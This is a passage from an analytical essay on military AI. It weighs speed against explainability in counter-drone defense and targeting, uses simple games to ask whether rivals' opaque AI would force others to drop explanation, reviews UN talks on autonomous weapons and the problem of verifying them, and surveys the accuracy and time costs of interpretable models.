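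This is the best argument for automatic fire in counter-drone defense, but it assumes that human review is the bottleneck. Boord and Hoffman note that a ship or battery can usually launch its weapons only one at a time. A launcher that fires every five seconds fires about 24 shots in two minutes. If the base has only that launcher, replacing the operators with software won't stop any more drones.

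The spacing of an attack matters as much as its size. Task & Purpose describes a ten-hour Houthi attack that included twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles, an average of one weapon every 43 minutes. The weapons surely didn't arrive at even intervals, and the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had only seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it. But gaps between weapons let a crew review one decision before making the next, which it can't do when the weapons all arrive together.

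Operators can also review a whole formation at once. An officer who sees 40 drones leave an enemy launch site and head for her base can decide within 20 seconds to fire on all of them. She risks hitting a friendly drone that has strayed into the group, but she has exercised more judgment than an operator who glances at each target in turn.

### A thousand planned targets

Suppose a headquarters has a list of 1,000 fixed targets. Reviewing the list takes about 5.6 person-hours at 20 seconds per target, and about 167 person-hours at ten minutes per target. Ten reviewers would need 33 minutes for the quick review and nearly 17 hours for the slow one. Fifty reviewers would need three hours and 20 minutes for the slow review.

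In this example, no missile is approaching the headquarters, so review time is limited by staff and patience. The ten-minute review also gives an officer time to compare images from different days, ask for a second source, and find out why the software nominated a building, which she can't do in 20 seconds.

Some targets will move, but a staff can review those first. If 50 of the thousand are mobile launchers, ten reviewers working in parallel can give each launcher ten minutes and finish in 50 minutes. The staff doesn't have to rush its review of fixed targets, such as bridges, just because the launchers might move.

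### What AI shortens, and what it doesn't

AI probably saves the most time in sensing. Whitely treats a quick, accurate track of the incoming missile as the key to engaging it in time, and the Navy's budget document calls for combining several sensors and processing their data in parallel. Software can pick a faint target out of radar clutter sooner than a person can, or search thousands of images while an analyst studies a few. But it can't help a radar detect a target that the Earth still blocks, or make a satellite pass overhead sooner.

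Signals already travel at close to the speed of light, so communication delays come from jammed links, full inboxes and people who don't pass messages on. Ordinary software could have forwarded the Stark lookout's warning. AI on board a weapon can remove the need for a link, but this also removes the person at the other end.

Part of the legal review of a strike is finding facts, such as whether a hospital is nearby, and AI can speed that up. A lawyer or commander still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can produce an answer instantly, but a commander who accepts it without thinking has skipped the review.

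AI speeds up weapon flight the least. A cruise missile at 250 meters per second takes 67 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometers, so cutting the review of the target from ten minutes to 20 seconds shortens the whole process by only about an eighth. Lasers cut the flight time to almost nothing, but Boord and Hoffman warn that they lose energy steeply with distance and work badly in fog or rain.

### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

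A memorandum on drone defense that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 is almost entirely about how fast officials approve weapons, not how fast operators use them. It requires the officials who review and approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that it also calls for commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.

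The memo calls for a single process to authorize tested systems on military networks in days or weeks, down from months. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than ten days. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

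None of this changes how much time an operator has to identify a drone. The memo leaves the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations unchanged, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

The counter-drone guidance does affect traceability. Officials must explain a denial in writing, and a corrected version dated 5 November tells them to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. If approval needs less justification than denial, a cautious official has a reason to approve. The memo also provides for interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, so that units can use a system while others finish its longer-term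 documentation. However, the rule against repeated reviews requires good build records, because it works only if somebody can show that two units have the same system in the same configuration.

Some of the delay has come from disorganization. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that, as of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the armed services kept separate lists of the sites covered by counter-drone authority that did not match.

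An earlier memo, from December 2025, does affect engagements. It replaced about ten older documents and gave commanders in the United States more discretion to act against drones, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* that commanders may now act beyond the boundary of their installation. If a drone approaches at 20 meters per second, each extra kilometer gives the guards another 50 seconds. They could use that time to identify the drone, or they could fire sooner.

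In February 2026, border officers near El Paso used a Pentagon laser to shoot down what they thought were drug cartel drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion piece. The officers hadn't coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which temporarily closed the airspace around the city's airport. Balloons drift no faster than the wind, so the officers probably had time to check the targets again before firing.

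## Would a rival's faster, opaque AI force others to give up explanation?

An armed force facing a rival's faster, opaque AI has good reason to abandon explanation only if the added speed is worth more than the added errors. That is probably the case for some tasks, such as stopping missiles close to a ship, but not for many others. Several governments, including the United States, have resisted international rules on military AI, but this is poor evidence that they have chosen opacity. Compliance with an agreement to keep AI explainable would be very hard to check.

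### The argument, step by step

The argument from speed runs as follows:

1. AI lets a force observe, decide and act faster.
2. The faster side usually wins.
3. Explanation slows a force down, because a machine has to produce it or a person has to read it before acting.
4. Rivals will not accept that delay.
5. A force that insists on explanation will therefore lose to one that doesn't, so it will have to drop the requirement.

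The conclusion contains a prediction as well as a warning. A force could lose because it kept its rules, or drop them in a contest it would have won with them in place.

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who headed the AI company SparkCognition, call this kind of conflict "hyperwar". C4ISRNet's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes vignettes from their original article in which swarms of autonomous weapons make decisions in real time without people. Husain and Allen expect the main result of the new technologies to be "the minimization of human decision-making" in most processes of war. In a 2021 talk summarized by NSI (2021), they said the time needed for the OODA loop would probably fall to near zero.

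*AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) calls for the United States to adopt "safer, more explainable AI systems" to keep its competitive edge. It does not conclude that armed forces should accept opaque machines. Its recommendation is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanation loses wars, unless the explaining happens before or after the fighting.

Some official documents also rely on the argument, including the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, although the fully autonomous systems it mentions wouldn't have to be opaque. Competition with China also drove Replicator, a 2023 program to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reports that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles. Kathleen Hicks,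 who promoted Replicator as deputy secretary of defense, had signed the Responsible AI memorandum two years earlier, so she evidently didn't think keeping pace with China meant giving up traceability.

### A two-player game

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how several drawbacks and benefits compare. A simple game makes the comparison explicit, but it is only an illustration, and its numbers are not measured.

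Two rival states each choose an explainable system or a faster, opaque one. If both choose explainable systems, each scores 0. If only one chooses an opaque system, it gains a from being faster, and the slower state loses a. Any state with an opaque system also loses c, the harm from errors that people would have caught with an explanation. If both choose opaque systems, neither is faster, so each loses only c and a further d for the risk that the two systems will react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene.

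| Own score, rival's score | Rival explainable | Rival opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Own system explainable | 0, 0 | −a, a − c |
| Own system opaque | a − c, −a | −c − d, −c − d |

Against a rival with an explainable system, switching to an opaque one changes a state's score from 0 to a − c, so the state gains if a is greater than c. Against a rival with an opaque system, switching changes the score from −a to −c − d, so the state gains if a is greater than c + d.

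If a is greater than c + d, a state does better with an opaque system whatever its rival does. With a = 5, c = 2 and d = 1, choosing opacity gives a state 3 instead of 0 if its rival's system is explainable, and −3 instead of −5 if its rival's system is opaque. Both states therefore choose opaque systems and score −3, although both would score 0 if they both kept explanation. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in this case the argument from speed is right about what states will do.

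Raising d to 4 puts a between c and c + d. Going opaque alone still scores 3, but if both states do it, each scores −6. A state that faces an opaque rival is now better off staying explainable, which scores −5. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. Here, each state wants to be the only one with an opaque system.

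A state in this position has to guess what its rival will do. If q is the probability that the rival goes opaque, the average gain from going opaque is a − c − q × d, which is positive when q is below (a − c)/d, or 3/4 here. A state should therefore go opaque if it puts the chance at 60 percent, but not if it puts it at 90 percent. If both states guess 60 percent, both go opaque and each ends up at −6.

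If a is less than c, staying explainable is better whatever the rival does. For example, with a = 5, c = 6 and d = 1, going opaque against an explainable rival scores −1, compared with 0 for staying explainable. Against an opaque rival, going opaque scores −7, compared with −5 for staying explainable.

| a, c, d | Opaque against an explainable rival (0 if explainable) | Opaque against an opaque rival (−5 if explainable) | Likely result |
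|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 3 | −3 | Both go opaque |
| 5, 2, 4 | 3 | −6 | One goes opaque and the other doesn't, or both misjudge |
| 5, 6, 1 | −1 | −7 | Both stay explainable |

### When falling behind costs more than getting ahead gains

In this game, a rival's switch to an opaque system makes opacity less attractive, because following the rival adds the loss d. But the game assumes that a side loses exactly as much by being slower as it gains by being faster, which is often untrue in war, so the result doesn't rule out that a rival could force others to give up explanation. A ship may sink because it reacts slightly slower than its enemy, yet gain little from reacting slightly faster.

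To allow for this, let b be the loss from being slower, and keep a for the gain from being faster. A state still gains by going opaque first only if a is greater than c. It does better by following a rival than by staying explainable if b is greater than c + d. With a = 2, b = 8, c = 3 and d = 1, a state that goes first scores −1 instead of 0, so neither state wants to go first. But a state whose rival has already switched scores −4 by following and −8 by staying explainable, so it will follow.

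This is an assurance game. Both states are content to keep explanation as long as each believes the other will, so a false rumour could make both abandon it. This version best fits the worry that a rival's faster, opaque AI would force others to give up explanation.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has described restraint in military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma". According to BTW Media, he meant that nations support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries don't follow the same rules. Strictly, that is closer to an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a state would choose the opaque system even if it were certain its adversaries would follow the rules. The difference matters for diplomacy because reassurance can solve an assurance game, but states in a prisoner's dilemma need some way to punish cheating.

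The two states may also weigh errors differently. A government that answers to voters and allies for civilian deaths may have a c of 6, while a rival that ignores such deaths has a c of 2. With a = 5 and d = 1 in the original game, the first state keeps its AI explainable and the second uses opaque AI. The first loses 5, but it would lose 7 by copying its rival, so even a rival's real advantage doesn't always justify imitation.

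### What counts toward the gain in speed

Only the speed that a force gains by giving up explanation counts toward a. The rest of AI's speed is available to both sides. Suppose a targeting cycle takes ten minutes without AI, 40 seconds with explainable AI and 30 seconds with opaque AI. The explainable system saves 560 of the 570 seconds that the opaque one saves, or 98 percent. Someone who compares the opaque system with the old manual process will greatly overestimate how much time explanation adds.

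Ten seconds can decide a fight against a supersonic missile, but they are worth almost nothing when a staff is planning to attack a bridge the next day. Because the advantage of speed varies so widely, an armed force may face a prisoner's dilemma in missile defense while explanation remains the better choice in planned strikes.

Faster decisions are also worth less when something else limits the force. If the bottleneck is a slow launcher, as it can be in drone defense, deciding faster gains the force almost nothing until it buys more launchers.

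It is also uncertain how much speed or accuracy an explainable system must sacrifice. If engineers can build one that is as fast and accurate as an opaque system, a rival gains no such advantage from opacity, and the argument fails for that task.

### Can an unreliable system give an advantage?

One objection is that a fast system gives its owner no advantage if it makes many mistakes, which in the game's terms means that c is greater than a. The objection is stronger in war than in most fields, because an enemy can deliberately raise c. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an opinion article from the National Defense University, that adversaries may exploit algorithms, steal or corrupt data, and manipulate models.

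If 40 drones attack a base, an opaque system might fire 40 interceptors before they arrive, while an explainable system, which needs a little longer for each target, might fire only 30. If every interceptor hits, the opaque system stops ten more drones.

The enemy then discovers that a cheap reflective panel makes a balloon look like a drone to either system's sensors, and mixes 40 of these balloons into the next attack. The opaque system can't tell the balloons from the drones and fires half its interceptors at balloons, so it stops 20 drones. The crew of the slower, explainable system waste six shots before they notice that the software is responding to the panel. After they tell it to ignore objects with panels, it stops 24 drones with the remaining shots.

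This result depends on the crew noticing the panel in time and on the real drones not carrying panels too. People under attack may well miss such a clue. Engineers could also retrain the opaque system that night without fully understanding its mistake, and by the next attack it might again be faster and better. Deception therefore makes an opaque system's advantage less dependable without making the system useless, and each loss of advantage lasts until someone detects and fixes the fault.

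In September 2026, Ukraine's delegate told a UN expert group that any responsible user of an autonomous weapon must be interested in whether it is reliable and predictable, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate called a draft paragraph with these requirements "ordinary common sense". Ukraine's support is notable because few states have more reason to want fast weapons. But the paragraph also contained the words "explainable" and "traceable", which the delegate's argument didn't address. As Wood argues, tests can show that a weapon is reliable without any explanation of its outputs. The delegate's statement also doesn't establish what Ukraine's army does at the front.

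### Acting on the wrong estimate

States act on their estimates of these drawbacks and benefits, and those estimates may be wrong. Speed is easy to measure in an exercise, but errors that happen only in rare conditions take many tests to find.

Annett and Giordano argue that pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation. If they are right, competition makes it harder to learn the value of c, and a force that hasn't looked for errors will tend to assume there are few. In the third set of numbers, a is 5, d is 1 and the true value of c is 6. If both states believe that c is 2, both choose opaque AI and expect to score −3, but they score −7.

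This may be the most likely way for the argument's prediction to come true. Rivals could push each other into giving up explanation even when both would have been better off keeping it, and they might not learn this until a war. Traceability offers some protection because build records and test reports let someone check whether the low estimate of c was based on evidence.

US policy is already based on the assumption that such checks needn't delay adoption much. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, treats speed and safety as parallel processes. This can work for software if testers have the power to withdraw a system when they find a serious fault. Without that power, testing produces a record of errors that nobody has to act on.

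### Escalation at machine speed

The cost d represents a danger that arises when two fast systems meet. Two patrol boats in a tense strait might each have software that answers any hostile act with a slightly stronger one after two seconds. One system mistakes a bird for a drone and fires. If an officer needs 30 seconds to find out what has happened, the boats will have exchanged 15 moves by then, even though each system may have done what its designers intended. If a person had to approve every response and took a minute to do so, the first shot would still be unanswered at 30 seconds.

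*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian policy institute CIGI, predicts that without shared limits on autonomous weapons, an escalatory spiral of accidents and miscalculations "will likely soon follow". CIGI supports such limits, but the spiral is plausible, and adding people who only watch a screen wouldn't stop it.

However, the problem is speed more than opacity. Two explainable systems could exchange the same 15 moves, and waiting for a person's approval would prevent that exchange even between opaque systems. The game assigns d to opaque systems only because it assumes they are the fast ones. Explanation would help mainly after the first shots, when one government wants to convince the other that it fired by mistake. A log showing the image of the bird and the label "drone" would be useful evidence if the other side believed it.

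d is hard to estimate because it depends on how two systems behave together, and no state can test its software against a rival's real software in peacetime. Annett and Giordano want planners and wargames to account for how AI changes the perception of threats, the options commanders notice and the pace of decisions. A wargame could show a lot about how officers react when events move too fast for them. But its designers would have to guess how the rival's software behaves, so a result such as "the crisis escalated in six games out of ten" would partly reflect that guess.

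### What rivals' behavior reveals

A minister at a summit on military AI in Spain said that "Russia and China are moving very fast", according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. He thought this made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflict zones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but their use has not become widespread.

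Evidence of this kind supports the claim that rivals want speed, but it is much less useful for judging whether their systems can be explained. A drone can find its own target with a simple, well-documented program or with a neural network that nobody understands, and an observer on the ground would see the same attack.

Diplomatic records are also a poor guide to whether a state keeps its military AI traceable. Bajak reports that by November 2023, China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed the US-initiated Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. That doesn't prove they don't care whether their AI is responsible. The United States has since refused to join several international efforts while keeping its own principle of traceability. Another government could likewise reject a pledge and still demand strict records from its engineers, since commanders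 anywhere have reason to distrust a weapon they can't control. A government that signs a pledge could also fail to follow it.

In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Most states wanted to delete it. Keeping the word could leave some weapons, such as those aimed only at equipment, outside any eventual rules. The four governments evidently want to stay free to build autonomous weapons. That fits the argument from speed, but it doesn't show that any of them wants weapons it can't explain.

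### Voluntary agreements

An agreement could change the incentives by making each state confident that its rivals will keep their AI explainable, or by penalizing those that don't. The voluntary agreements so far have done little of either, and support for them has fallen.

The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. CIGI notes that China endorsed the declaration of the 2023 summit in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action", but China abstained. At the third summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed. They included Canada, France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine, but not China or the United States.

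The United States also changed its position at the UN General Assembly, voting for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation objected that the resolution could lead to a system of global governance. The resolution set up three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

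A voluntary pledge is unlikely to change much if states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state gains by breaking it. It could do more in an assurance game, where states mainly need to know each other's intentions. But a state that signed before and later declined to may alarm its rivals more than one that never signed, because they will wonder what it has decided to build.

### How "traceable" dropped out of the UN text

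The main talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Those states set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Just Security. Decisions in these talks require consensus, so a single state can block them.

The experts disagreed for months over whether their text should require weapons to be traceable. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained in January 2026 that the draft lacked previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. By the group's last session, which began on 31 August, the draft included "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". Mexico and Peru supported the terms, which Mexico considered a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Australia pointed out that the words have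 separate technical meanings and proposed adding "adequately", so that a system would need to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. Singapore also wanted a qualifier.

The United Kingdom objected to "traceable". Its delegate explained that the term generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Because this is closely related to explainability, the delegate suggested that the text refer only to explainability. That would be simpler, but a developer could then supply a heat map for each output and keep no record of the training data, and an investigator would struggle to discover why the software had learned to make a mistake.

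Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. The group, which campaigns for a treaty, says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. The text does affirm that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. However, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, had argued in August that adequate predictability and reliability are essential to meaningful human control. Without them, a person may be able to switch a weapon on and off but not know what it will do in between.

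IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two countries also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. If that review had applied to every target before an attack, it would have ruled out any weapon that engages at machine speed, including automatic guns that defend ships. The US position is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Speed seems a weaker reason to remove "traceable", since an armed force can keep build records and logs without delaying a shot. Washington may have objected more to international rules than to traceability itself.

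### The November 2026 review conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 percent of its members, which would be enough to win most votes. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching the negotiations at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal on the last night. Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. A plan for a binding protocol became a plan for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past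 three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions".

The states agreed to continue this work for two more years, until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

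The talks could still produce a useful agreement, and delegates could restore the words they removed. But any state can veto the result, including those with the most to lose from limits on their weapons. Willing states could write a treaty elsewhere without Russia or the United States. That treaty would strengthen the norm among its members but do little to reassure a state whose main rival had stayed out.

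### Could anyone check?

Even a treaty that every major power signed would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a gun, but whether a weapon's AI is explainable depends on its software, which they can't see from outside, and on what its users understand.

A weapon's speed wouldn't show whether its software is opaque. An automatic gun can fire within a second because it follows a simple rule that its designers can state in full, while an opaque network may be slow. The same drone could carry either kind of software, and a technician could swap them between inspections.

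Inspectors would therefore need access to the software, and a state would have good reason to refuse. An explanation of why a classifier labels a vehicle hostile reveals which features the classifier relies on, and a rival could use this to design decoys. Better explanations may therefore be more dangerous to share. A state could let inspectors see an old version, but they would learn little about the weapon in service. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, could show that a particular weapon carried the software they had inspected, but not that the software was explainable or that the state hadn't changed it after the check.

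Inspectors would also need a standard for judging explanations, because a state could demonstrate a program that printed a fluent reason for each target whether or not it was true. To test an explanation, inspectors would have to change the input on the actual weapon many times and check whether the output changed as the explanation predicted. They would then have to find out whether an ordinary operator could use the explanation.

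The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, would let states keep a minimum number of otherwise forbidden weapons for training and to develop countermeasures. This exception is sensible because a force has to study the weapons it may face, but it could also let a state caught with a forbidden system claim that it was for research.

How much this matters depends on how long a violation would go undetected. If two states play the prisoner's dilemma with a = 5, c = 2 and d = 1 once a year for ten years, a state that secretly goes opaque scores 3 a year until its rival finds out and follows. After that, each scores −3 a year. If the rival finds out after two years, the cheat scores a total of 6 − 24 = −18, much worse than the 0 it would have scored by complying. If discovery takes seven years, the cheat scores 21 − 9 = 12. Cheating breaks even if discovery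 takes five years, and a software change could easily stay hidden longer than that.

States could check how a weapon behaves more easily than how its software makes decisions. They could agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, limit how many they deploy there, or give notice of exercises. They could also exchange information on how they review new weapons, which the United Kingdom recommended to the UN experts as a way to build confidence. Such exchanges would be most useful in an assurance game, where neither state wants to cheat if it trusts the other.

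Limits of this kind would mainly reduce the danger of escalation, but that would also give governments more reason to build fast, opaque weapons. With a = 5 and c = 2, lowering d from 4 to 1 turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. A state that would have kept explanation for fear of escalation now finds it safe to follow its rival, and both go opaque. The agreement might still be worth having, because it would make the weapons less harmful. Each state would score −3 when both go opaque, instead of −6 without the agreement.

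## Does an explainable system have to be slower or less accurate?

An explainable system doesn't have to be slower or less accurate, but it often is when it works with images or language. For data in tables, simple models that people can read often match opaque ones. In tests from 2026, the better image classifiers that work through concepts people can name lost 0.4 to 12 percentage points of accuracy. Explaining one output can add anywhere from no computing time to about a minute. Some explanations that look convincing reveal little about the model.

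### Rudin's argument

DARPA assumed in 2016 that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a "myth" that this trade-off necessarily exists. She wants designers to build interpretable models, which people can follow directly without a separate method to explain them. Her strongest claim is that neural networks often do no better on structured data than much simpler models, such as a short list of rules. Structured data means tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or the year a cable was installed.

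One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where interpretability improved accuracy. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 percent in performance. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which helped it find and correct faults in the data. The most accurate models it found were simple ones with a few meaningful inputs.

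Another example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that an algorithm found three rules about age, sex and past offenses that were about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Having so many factors also makes data entry errors likely. If clerks get each of 130 answers wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one error. But we can't conclude much about neural networks from this comparison, because COMPAS isn't one. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that it would be interpretable if the company published it.

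Some military data is structured too. Once a ship's radar has tracked an object, the software has a row of numbers for its speed, height, heading and distance from the nearest airline route. A rule such as "faster than 250 meters per second, below 50 meters and closing on the ship" takes almost no time to apply, and an officer can read it beforehand. So for some decisions with very short deadlines, an interpretable model may also be the fastest one. Rudin's evidence is civilian, though, and doesn't show that simple rules can distinguish a missile from a false echo while an enemy is jamming the radar.

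Images are harder because a single pixel's brightness means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks perform much better on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She claims only that designers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy.

She also concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time to build, but thinks this is worthwhile when the stakes are high. She has suggested banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) expects that such a rule, with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, would rarely permit a black box. Her weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A military buyer would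 probably find this more useful than a ban, since the report would show how much accuracy they would lose by choosing an explainable system.

### What named concepts cost in image recognition

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that has to base its classification on concepts people can name. At the checkpoint, it might first estimate whether the picture contains a long tube, a gun mount or farm equipment. It would then multiply each estimate by a weight and add the results to get a score for "hostile vehicle". The operator could see which concepts raised the score and cancel one that was plainly wrong.

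In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues built concept bottleneck models from ordinary opaque networks. They used a second network to separate the patterns the original network had learned, had a language model name each pattern from example pictures, and trained a new layer to detect the named concepts. They limited the classifier so that, on average, about five concepts accounted for at least 95 percent of the score for a label.

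In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) started from concepts suggested by a language model. Training the final classifier partly to imitate an opaque one recovered some of the lost accuracy.

| Images | Study | Opaque | Through concepts | Extra errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 1,000 kinds | De Santis and colleagues | 76.15% | 72.18% | 40 |
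| Bird species | De Santis and colleagues | 76.67% | 73.70% | 30 |
| Skin lesions | De Santis and colleagues | 79.37% | 72.75% | 66 |
| Everyday objects, 100 kinds | Tapli and colleagues | 91.30% | 85.47% | 58 |
| Places | Tapli and colleagues | 47.33% | 35.44% | 119 |
| Everyday objects, 100 kinds, with a stronger network | Tapli and colleagues | 96.56% | 96.14% | 4 |

Every row shows some loss of accuracy, but the loss seems to be shrinking. An older method that De Santis and colleagues tested under the same limit scored 62.20 percent on the 1,000 kinds of object, 10 points below their own method. The last row suggests that better networks may close much of the gap, at least on easy pictures. None of these tests used military images, and the error rate on birds is a poor guide to the error rate on camouflaged trucks.

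In return for some lost accuracy, users can find and correct mistakes. In one case, the skin-lesion model wrongly diagnosed a cancer because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there. When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the right answer. A doctor who knew what such nests look like could have made the same correction, and an operator could similarly cancel "gun mount" if she saw irrigation pipes.

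The correction works only if the classifier uses the concepts for what their names mean. Tapli and colleagues found that some models of this type were over 85 percent accurate even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. This can happen because, if one layer multiplies the image's features by a matrix A to get concepts and the next multiplies the concepts by a matrix B to get labels, the result is the same as multiplying the features by the single matrix BA. Training can find whatever BA works best, regardless of what the concepts are called.

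Their remedy was to put a nonlinear step between the features and the concepts, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. Using random strings as concepts then lowered the model's accuracy on the 100 kinds of object by about 25 points, which shows that the choice of concepts had begun to matter. But the model was still about 60 percent accurate, compared with 1 percent for guessing, so useful information was evidently still passing through meaningless names. Even in a good concept model, a neural network detects each concept in a way nobody can read, so the operator can learn that the software found a gun mount but not why.

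### The price in language models

The trade-off can be far worse for language models, the programs that generate text and computer code. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to build small language models that people could fully understand. The researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

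They then looked for the smallest part of a model, or circuit, that could do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One, which selected the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in a program, had 12 parts and 9 connections. Another counted open brackets by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

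An armed force would want to find that kind of fault before an enemy did, but this method takes a lot of computing and researcher time. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. If running time rose in proportion to computing, an answer that took 10 milliseconds would take between one and ten seconds on the same processor. A researcher also needed about a day to interpret each circuit. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the extra computing as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of keeping larger sparse models interpretable.

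The company Guide Labs makes a much more optimistic claim. It trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that this imposed a small penalty that stayed the same as the company trained larger models. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training.

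If that holds up, the trade-off for language models is much milder than OpenAI's work suggests. But the claim comes from the model's developer, and the two projects had different goals. OpenAI's researchers wanted to trace the whole calculation, while Guide Labs explains its last stage. The Guide Labs model also has concepts without human names and a remainder that no concept covers. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the possibility that the named concepts make the model look interpretable without causally affecting its decisions.

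### How long an explanation takes

An interpretable model needs no extra step to explain its answer, because its reasons are part of the calculation that produced the answer. A rule list can show the rule it applied, and a concept model can show the concepts that scored highest.

The quickest common way to explain an opaque network's output is a heat map based on gradients. A gradient measures how much the network's score would change if an input changed slightly. If the score were 3x + 0.1y, the gradient would be 3 for x and 0.1 for y, so x would matter more. A computer can find the gradients for all the pixels at once by working backward through the network, which takes about as long as one or two ordinary passes.

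Methods such as RISE, which hides random parts of an image, have to run the network again for each altered image. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds and the method needs 4,000 passes, running them in sequence takes 40 seconds. Twenty processors could share the passes and finish in two seconds, but a small drone is unlikely to carry that many.

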